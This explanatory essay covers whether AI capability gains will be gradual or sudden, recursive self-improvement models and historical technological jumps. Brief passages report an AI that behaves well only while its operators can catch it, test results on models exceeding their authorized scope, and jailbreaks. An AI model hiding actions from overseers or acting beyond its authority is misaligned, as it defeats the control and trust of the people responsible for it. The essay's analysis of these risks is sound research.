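# Gradual and sudden gains in AI capability, and the staged deployment of autonomous systems

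## What counts as a gradual or a sudden gain

Researchers disagree about whether the largest improvements in artificial intelligence (AI) will come gradually or suddenly. Gains are gradual if each new system is somewhat better than the last and people have time to study it, use it and correct its faults before a stronger one appears. They are sudden if a new system is far stronger than anything before it. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much freedom to give an AI system, because trust in a machine usually rests on experience with earlier, weaker versions.

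AI progress over one recent period can look gradual or sudden, depending on the measure. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research group Epoch AI's measure of general AI ability. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI puts the trend at 14 points a year, so the rise was about in line with it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive puzzles, the best score rose from about 0.5% in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) to 62.7% six months later, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Meanwhile, the share of US firms using AI rose only from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing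 workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (August 2026).

These numbers do not conflict. They measure different things, and they belong to different moments in the life of a technology.

### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Examples include ARC-AGI-3 and sets of programming problems with automatic checks. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but once the best models solve nearly every task, their scores can hardly rise even if their abilities keep improving.

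A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes an index that draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores for each model. But a single number hides uneven progress. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 167.

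The time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. Researchers establish how long skilled people need for each task in a set, have a model attempt the same tasks, and find the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, most often 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organization RAND, reports that the evaluation group METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours in December 2025. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, and the researchers checked it.) At that time horizon, the model could be expected to complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The figure does not describe how long the model itself worked, and a user who wanted it to succeed four times out of five would have to give it shorter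 tasks.

### Jump and pace

Pace is how much capability rises per year. A jump, which some writers call a discontinuity, is a gain far larger than the earlier trend predicted for that moment. One way to express its size is in years of ordinary progress:

lead over trend = (observed score − predicted score) ÷ yearly pace

A trend of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 predicts a score of about 165 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which put it one point ahead of the trend, or less than a month of progress. A score of 193 on the same date would have put it two years ahead, and most people would call that a jump. There is no natural boundary between the two cases, so any count of jumps depends on the chosen threshold.

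AI capability can improve quickly without sudden jumps. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. But after OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, no model in Epoch AI's table up to June 2026 beat the previous record by much more than three points.

The ARC-AGI-3 result is harder to classify. The test was six months old, so there was little earlier trend to compare it with. The result also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to the model and handles its replies. EconoTimes reports that the ARC Prize Foundation recorded 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with another. A gap that large is a reason to compare scores only when the harness is the same.

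The choice of scale also matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, it produces a paper in a minor journal, and the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Its IQ grows at the same rate throughout, but someone who looked only at the effects on society would see a sudden jump. A claim that progress is gradual or sudden is therefore incomplete unless the measure is specified.

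### Laboratory, release and adoption

Whether a gain counts as gradual or sudden depends as much on which date is used as on how capability is measured. A capability first exists in a laboratory, where the developer may already use it for its own work. The developer may not release it to customers or the public until months later, and it can take years or decades more to come into wide use.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities by itself, illustrates the early part of this sequence. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that partner organizations were using the model to find and fix bugs before its public release. In June 2026, 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos. An outsider who followed only public releases would have dated the capability too late.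 Release dates can also be ambiguous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 as a model of the same class that it had made safe for general use, then suspended access and later restored it.

Delays of this kind can make steady progress look like a jump on a chart. Suppose a developer improves its models by 14 index points a year but releases nothing for six months. Its next release will score seven points above the last one, although its staff saw the improvement happen gradually. A developer can also make a large advance internally and release weaker versions of it over several months, so that a sudden gain looks gradual.

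Long-run forecasts put the two dates much further apart. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to install the machines, the median was 2116. Wording may explain part of this 69-year gap but hardly all of it, since Sarma and colleagues note that framing alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years.

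### Takeoff, and why "slow" is fast

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The usual mechanism is feedback, in which AI systems help build better ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a world with no takeoff as one where past AI progress does not speed up later progress.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts sets out, called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The start and end of a takeoff are vague, however, and in 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that doesn't depend on them. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He added a parallel condition that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year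 doubling.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. World output now doubles about every 25 years, by Astral Codex Ten's figure, which corresponds to growth of just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. The slow takeoff would thus multiply today's growth rate by six or seven, and growth would then accelerate further.

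A slow takeoff could also feel abrupt to those living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labor, so total output is the sum of the two, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, because tripling the AI half then takes the total from two units to about four. Four years earlier, AI produced only about 1% as much as humans did. If human output also grows by 3% a year, total growth is roughly 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the four years before the doubling. Output more than doubles over those four years, so the case passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, even though most of the growth comes in the last two.

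*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far away, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. A slow takeoff could bring the strongest systems sooner, because useful weaker systems could speed up the whole process. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent in this debate, disputes this framing. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he points out that people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to be further in the future.

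Christiano's test has another limitation, which follows from the difference between the three dates. World output responds to AI only when people use it. If regulators or cautious firms keep good systems off the market, capability could climb steadily in the laboratory while output stayed on its old path, and the test might classify the takeoff as fast. Other definitions use different points in the sequence. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This definition tracks capability, whether or not anyone has installed the systems. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay by Ajeya Cotra in Planned Obsolescence, looks at effects instead. It considers how many years of progress at the old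 human pace fields such as batteries and robotics will make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. Even the view Cotra labels slow leads to an unrecognizable world within years.

The main positions differ on what happens before the most powerful systems arrive. Yudkowsky expects world economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI abruptly becomes strong enough to kill everyone. Christiano expects weaker AI to transform the economy first, although Astral Codex Ten reports that he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change the economy over decades, because people and institutions take that long to adopt new methods.

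### Why the question bears on deployment

Reliability is how often a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. It differs from capability, since a model may be able to do something and still fail at it one time in five. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that, on a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five independent attempts. If every question were equally hard, that would imply success on about 91% of single attempts, because 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.625. If instead the model always solved some questions and always failed the rest, its single-attempt rate would also be 62.5%, and it would need different supervision than in the first case.

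Calibrated trust is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. A driver with calibrated trust lets an assistance system hold the lane on a dry highway but takes the wheel at roadworks. Staged deployment is a way to develop such trust. An organization expands a system's users, tasks or freedom of action in steps, and takes each step only if the evidence from the last one supports it. A hospital might let a program draft letters for a doctor to sign, count the errors for some months, and only then allow it to send routine letters alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a rollout to a limited set of organizations, with wider access over the following days. Such a rollout is staged deployment only if bad results from the first users would hold back wider access.

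Staged deployment depends on intermediate systems, and a sudden jump in capability would skip them. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers now fix these weaknesses in the next version. If the next version might be too powerful to modify safely, they would have to find the weaknesses before deploying it.

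People also have to use the intermediate systems. Yudkowsky, as Astral Codex Ten relates, thinks AI might end the world before ordinary buyers can get a self-driving car, because only the cars need government approval. Even if that forecast is wrong, a system that nobody is allowed to operate builds up no record on the road. A model used only inside its developer's offices does build up a record, but outsiders mostly cannot check it.

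Finally, the record of earlier systems is useful only if later systems are similar enough to them. A small gain in ability can make a later system behave differently. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide most of its actions from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they might catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide all of them. A later model can also behave much better than experience with an earlier one would lead people to expect. OpenAI says that on a test of whether models exceed their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

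Fast progress, even when smooth, makes staged deployment harder. At 14 index points a year, the newest models at the end of a twelve-month trial are almost as far above the system on trial as GPT-6 Astra is above GPT-5. The organization then has a year of evidence about a model it may already want to replace, and must judge how much of that evidence applies to the replacement.

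## Theory: could AI research speed itself up abruptly?

Theorists describe two routes to an abrupt takeoff. Researchers might find a missing ingredient that makes one system far more capable than its predecessor in a single jump. Or AI might take over AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. In that case, every step could be small, but outsiders might have only months to respond to changes they expected to take years.

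### Missing ingredients and worse versions

Yudkowsky thinks a jump is likely because many inventions do nothing useful until someone has the central idea. He argues that the Wright brothers did not succeed by giving the last failed plane four times the wingspan. The Hiroshima bomb came from a new way of making bombs, and no slightly worse nuclear bomb preceded it. He expects the first AI that transforms the world to follow a similar discovery.

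His best-known evidence is human evolution. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the argument, chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. Monkeys and chimpanzees live in much the same way, but humans developed language, mathematics and spacecraft. If AI resembles brains in this respect, developers could enlarge their models repeatedly with ordinary results, then enlarge them once more and get a system far more capable than people.

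Evolution produced intermediate forms over the seven million years between chimpanzees and humans. *Homo erectus*, for example, probably had language but no mathematics. Astral Codex Ten maps the 500 million years since the Cambrian period onto the history of AI since 1955, so that seven million years correspond to about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably could not double world output, so going from that level to human-level AI in one year would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. The blog calls this comparison forced, and nothing suggests that the two histories run at proportional speeds.

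Christiano replies that whoever can build a valuable system could usually have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and the worse one would have been valuable too. He grants that the chimpanzee case is awkward for his view, but thinks it arose because evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could greatly improve those abilities. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight once it does. AI companies, by contrast, are looking hard for useful abilities, so they should find easy improvements early and one at a time.

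Yudkowsky accepts part of this reply, agreeing that deliberate work on general ability should change the shape of the curve. But he points out that evolution didn't select early humans for nuclear engineering either, and a brain that evolved for chipping flint turned out to be general enough to do it. He sees no good reason to expect that AI must first pass through a stage where it has most of the depth and breadth of human intelligence but a tenth of its practical effect.

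Yudkowsky's argument requires that some abilities depend on a component that is nearly useless until it is complete, and that developers cannot get closer to completing it by improving what they already measure. Christiano's requires that developers measure and invest in the abilities that will matter most, and that enough developers compete that no large available improvement goes unused. His argument is therefore much weaker for abilities that nobody trains or tests for, and he says himself that features of a technology can change rapidly when its designers are not trying to improve them. For example, a model's commercial value could rise steadily while some untested and dangerous skill appeared suddenly.

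Analogies do not decide between the two, because hand-picked examples, such as Yudkowsky's Bitcoin and the Go program AlphaGo or Christiano's ships and chess engines, are weak evidence of how often technologies jump. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identifies a more basic issue, the returns on cognitive reinvestment, which are the gains in intelligence a mind gets by applying its intelligence to improving itself. To illustrate why past trends might not hold, he imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would experience the equivalent of the time between Socrates and Alan Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be strange if they still needed a year and a half to double the density of computer chips.

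Christiano also expects AI that improves AI to produce runaway growth. He adds that AI mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so progress will already have sped up by the time the great version exists. On this point the two men disagree about quantities, and a simple model can show which ones matter.

### The feedback loop

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine whether it would. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and that the stock of computer hardware stays fixed, so further gains must come from better software. This scenario, which Davidson called a software-only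 singularity in his earlier compute-centered report for Open Philanthropy, does not require a jump in capability at any point.

Eth and Davidson begin with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued, all later doublings would fit within eight months of the start. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

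The general version needs three steps. Let E be all the research effort that has ever gone into AI software, and let S be the level of the software, measured by how much research it can do on the fixed hardware. The return to research, r, is the number of times S doubles when E doubles once. In symbols, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

S ∝ E^r

Once AI does all the research, the effort added each month is proportional to S:

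dE/dt ∝ S

The growth of S is its sensitivity to effort multiplied by the growth of effort. That sensitivity is proportional to E^(r−1), which equals S^(1−1/r) up to a constant. Multiplying by S gives:

dS/dt ∝ S^(1−1/r) × S = S^(2−1/r)

At r = 1 the exponent is 1 and software grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. For other values, each doubling takes 2^(1/r−1) times as long as the one before it. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

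| Return to research (r) | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 12, 13.8, 15.9, 18.4, 21.2 | about 247 months |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 120 months |
| 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | about 70 months |

At r = 0.83, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. At r = 1.25, each takes 13% less time, and the doublings never take more than about 93 months in total, however many there are. The first ten take 70 months, the next ten take 17, and the ten after that take a little over four. For several years an observer would see brisk but unremarkable progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Once this number exceeds 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next,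 even if nobody can see an acceleration yet. Progress can also be rapid while the number is below 1.

No real computer could complete the infinite number of doublings that the equation produces in 93 months. After forty doublings the software would be about a trillion times as productive as at the start, and the next doubling would take less than a day and a half. Long before then, r would have to fall. Signals travel through hardware at a limited speed, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. Individual components have limits too. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can be improved at most twofold. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that nobody knows how far these limits lie above the first fully automated researchers. The model therefore predicts the direction of change near the starting point much more reliably than the level the software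 eventually reaches.

How abrupt the change would be also depends on the starting pace. Eth and Davidson estimate that a developer with enough computing power to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. They guess that a workforce that large could cut the time for the first doubling to one month. At r = 3, all the doublings together would then take less than three months. At r = 0.7, progress would slow from the beginning, but software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year.

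A feedback loop that slows down over time can thus still produce a burst of progress. In another of their examples, the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. The first year then brings about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, the second year 1.5 and the third year one. Much depends on how efficiently the first automated researchers run. If they need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

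### Is r above 1?

Eth and Davidson conclude that r probably exceeds 1. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of AI software efficiency by the growth rate of the number of human researchers, which works if both have grown steadily. They measure software progress by how fast the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen, and draw on several estimates. Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency for language models doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on a doubling time of about six months, and note that this leaves out many new abilities.

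*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by nine economists, uses the same ratio. It assumes that research effort at the leading laboratories triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months. Dividing 7.6 by the software's doubling time in months gives r. Eth and Davidson's six months gives r = 1.26, and Epoch AI's eight months gives r = 0.95. The ends of Epoch AI's confidence interval give 0.54 and 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their own calculation that efficiency also triples each year, which puts r at exactly 1, the boundary between acceleration and fizzling.

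The estimates they collect from other researchers vary even more. A tenfold yearly gain across all parts of model development would imply r = 2.1, while a 2.5-fold gain in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, would imply r = 0.83. This range includes both of the unequal cases in the table.

The ratio describes human researchers who received more computing power every year, so more precise efficiency data would not remove the uncertainty. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, a ratio based on researchers alone overstates what AI researchers could achieve with fixed hardware.

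### Scarce computing power and slow training

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power, and automating the researchers would not by itself provide more chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The simple model assumed that a 1% improvement in software raises effective research effort by 1%. If it instead raises effort by a%, the growth equation becomes dS/dt ∝ S^(1−1/r+a), and progress accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. With r = 1.25, a has to exceed 0.8. If thought and experiments contribute equally and better software increases only the thought, a is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. If researchers can do nothing without more experiments, a is zero and progress can't accelerate at any value of r.

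Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. A method that halves the compute needed to train a given model lets researchers train twice as many such models on the same chips. If every experiment benefits in this way, a rises back towards 1. The argument depends on small experiments showing what will work in large models. It fails if researchers have to test each idea at the largest scale, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to build larger models.

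The evidence on this point is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well labor can substitute for experimental computing power was inconclusive. They give more weight to a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5 times a year for models at the largest scale but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. If new methods help mainly in very large training runs, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop benefiting from them. Another explanation is that researchers expected to have more computing power each year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work without it. A workforce of AI researchers with fixed hardware would have reason to look for them.

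Training time is a separate constraint, because new software cannot contribute to research until developers have trained a model that uses it, and a training run can take months. In the table's r = 1.25 case, the eleventh doubling takes three months. If each doubling required a new model and each model took three months to train, the acceleration would end there. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but that would leave less of the gains for making the model more capable. Improvements that need no new pretraining avoid the delay. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements to prompting, fine-tuning or the software around a model often raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, at least in particular domains.

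Eth and Davidson accept that these constraints would slow a software explosion, and claim only that plausible workarounds exist. Their assumption of fixed hardware is pessimistic in one respect, since a company with better AI earns more and can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in an extended version of their model, though they expect it to work more slowly.

### Tasks left to people

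Until AI can do all of the research, the remaining human tasks limit the whole process. If coding takes half of research time and becomes free, researchers can spend all their hours on the other half, and output at most doubles. More generally, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, and the tasks must stay in fixed proportion, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Writing much more code with AI does not speed up research by the same amount, because coding is only part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that code merged per engineer per day had risen about eightfold since 2024. If that meant coding had become eight times as fast, and if coding was half of the work, research would speed up by a factor of 1.8. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, so the true speedup could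 well be lower.

The same formula also supports an argument for abruptness. Automating 50% of the work can at most double the pace of research, even if the automated tasks take no time. The limit is tenfold at 90%, twentyfold at 95% and a hundredfold at 99%. If automation advanced at a constant rate, research would therefore speed up only modestly for a long time and then enormously. This picture does include Christiano's mediocre self-improvers, in the years when research runs two or three times as fast as before. Whether those years would give enough warning depends on how quickly automation moves through the last tenth of the tasks, which the formula does not predict.

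Fixed proportions are a strong assumption. If coding took researchers no time, they might run ten rough experiments where they used to think carefully about one, and output could then more than double. On the other hand, AI takes the easiest gains first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but reaches only the low fruit. Cunningham and Shetty show how this could cause a "growth spurt". If training a model involves two necessary processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

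They expect such spurts where a computer can easily check the result, as when the aim is to make a program run faster. It is harder to check whether a new model design is better, because someone has to train the model. For the same reason, AI might improve quickly at optimizing algorithms and at mathematics but slowly at work that depends on judgment. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. It could satisfy every condition for self-sustaining progress in the laboratory and still have little effect on economic growth.

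### How strong is the loop today?

Several publications in September 2026 applied this reasoning to current systems and reached different conclusions. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* urges heads of government to prepare. Its many authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They point out that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. In their view, preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting feedback could overcome both diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

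One of GovAI's main pieces of evidence is Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. That level is still modest. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest stayed the same, output could rise by at most 35%. The speed of the increase is more striking, and GovAI's case rests largely on extrapolating such trends.

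Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. They find that multiplying effective computing power by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points. With r = 1, the loop sustains itself if those 6.5 points provide enough extra research effort to repeat the gain, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual increase per point, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If the whole gain came during those 16 points, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is less than the required 15%, so the loop was too weak to sustain itself over that period.

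The conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, each point adds only 2% to 4%. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as one estimate above suggests, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the 9% that each point adds under the fourfold figure. And if the fourfold gain had come entirely within the last eight points, each of those would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note for METR (2026), two of them add that there is no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks.

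The futurist Ramez Naam is more skeptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His view is closer to that of Cunningham and colleagues than it looks. By their figures, the loop falls short by a factor of less than two, but replacing the fourfold estimate with the survey's gains of 1.4 to 2 times increases the shortfall to between 3.5 and 7. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how much AI speeds up real researchers, which nobody has measured well. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

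Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarizes his other arguments: that AI automates only short pieces of the research process, that further progress will need exponentially more money and computing power, and that the overall rate of progress shows no acceleration yet. The last point is weaker than it seems, because a feedback loop just above the threshold looks ordinary for its first several doublings. It is also disputed, because METR has attributed most of a recent acceleration inside Anthropic to AI.

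The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. As Noahpinion reports, they show that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. This is evidence against r being very large, but it does not show that r is below 1, since even the accelerating case in Eth and Davidson's example needs more papers for each doubling. Also, if laboratories raise spending mainly to buy chips, the growth in spending is weak evidence of what a much larger research workforce could do with the chips it has.

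The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different events. GovAI warns of years of progress compressed into months, and a large new workforce could cause something close to that even if the feedback loop then died out, as in the three-day example. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating without any growth in chips or staff. A government could accept their estimate that the loop is still too weak for that and still have good reason to prepare for a short burst of rapid progress.

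The two groups want much the same facts from AI companies. GovAI asks governments to require companies to report the extent of automation and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that companies could release, including the cost of running AI models for internal research, on which they found no public data. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months, but it did not disclose the share itself. Researchers can use theory to work out how large such quantities would have to be for an abrupt takeoff, but they need measurements from inside the companies to find out whether the quantities are that large.

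## Past technologies: jumps in performance and S-curves of adoption

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is a more systematic guide to how often technologies jump than Yudkowsky's and Christiano's examples. Over several years, the research group collected dozens of technological records, such as the longest bridge and the most powerful explosive, and looked for sudden leaps in them. These records describe the best example of a technology at each date, whereas the number of people using a technology usually grows much more smoothly.

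### Measuring a jump in years

The procedure, which AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes, starts with a measure for which historical data exist. For each new record, the researchers work out how fast the measure had been rising beforehand. Then they calculate:

size of jump = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last record

In their example, the last record was 600 units five years ago, and the measure had been rising by two units a year. A new device now reaches 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. This equals the lead over trend, because the old trend predicted 610 by now and (800 − 610) ÷ 2 = 95.

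AI Impacts classes jumps of ten to a hundred years as moderate and bigger ones as large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the new value surprising. Columbus's second voyage shows why this check is necessary. By the formula, it was a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic, but only because his first voyage had been slow. AI Impacts suspects that the difference had nothing to do with technology, since crossing times varied a lot, the crew had gained experience, and Columbus now knew where he was going.

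### What the search found

People sent AI Impacts about ninety suggestions of technologies whose performance might have jumped, some in response to a reward. The group found usable data for only some of these, which gave it 38 trends in about 21 areas. It counted 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of which equaled at least a hundred years. Most occurred in sparse or noisy data. Only ten events produced a large jump away from a clear trend. Katja Grace, who led the study, describes each of these events in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

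| Event | Record | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
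| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Fastest passenger crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Fastest delivery of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

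Several famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that started the current period of AI research in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition. The power of particle accelerators and the capacity of communication cables rose smoothly.

Jumps were most common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship. Grace counted 4.6 jumps per trend for such features and 0.7 for all other measures. This fits Christiano's view that a technology changes abruptly where its designers are not trying hard to improve it. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic also rose in small steps while shipping lines competed for it, then in bigger steps after planes had taken over and fewer people cared about it. AI Impacts treats this as weak support for Christiano's view. Nuclear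 weapons are a counterexample, since the United States invested heavily in making them.

### Bombs, planes and ships

Over about a thousand years, the energy in a kilogram of the best explosive rose from roughly half that of TNT to twice that of TNT, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight. That was another 11 doublings, which would have taken some 5,600 years at the old rate. Using more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years, and other assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000.

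However, the bomb may not have made explosive power any cheaper. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while each additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Spreading the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises that figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough, since the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. But on these figures, destruction per dollar made no great leap in 1945, even though the destructive power a single plane could carry made the largest leap in history.

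AI Impacts attributes the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons mainly to the fact that atomic nuclei hold vastly more energy than chemical bonds. Grace adds that by the time physicists understood such weapons were possible, they were already worth a huge effort. Governments therefore had no reason to spend decades on weaker versions first.

The record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped for a different reason in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across in a modified bomber. They flew at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but none had been able to fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without landing, so their speed did not affect the record. The Wright brothers' first plane reached about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it had been able to cross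 the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of the liners. Instead, sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the record as a single jump.

Grace finds the same pattern in the first intercontinental missile. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so the first one was bound to be much faster than any plane. Someone could have predicted the jump from trends in the range and speed of rockets, but not from the record of Atlantic crossings.

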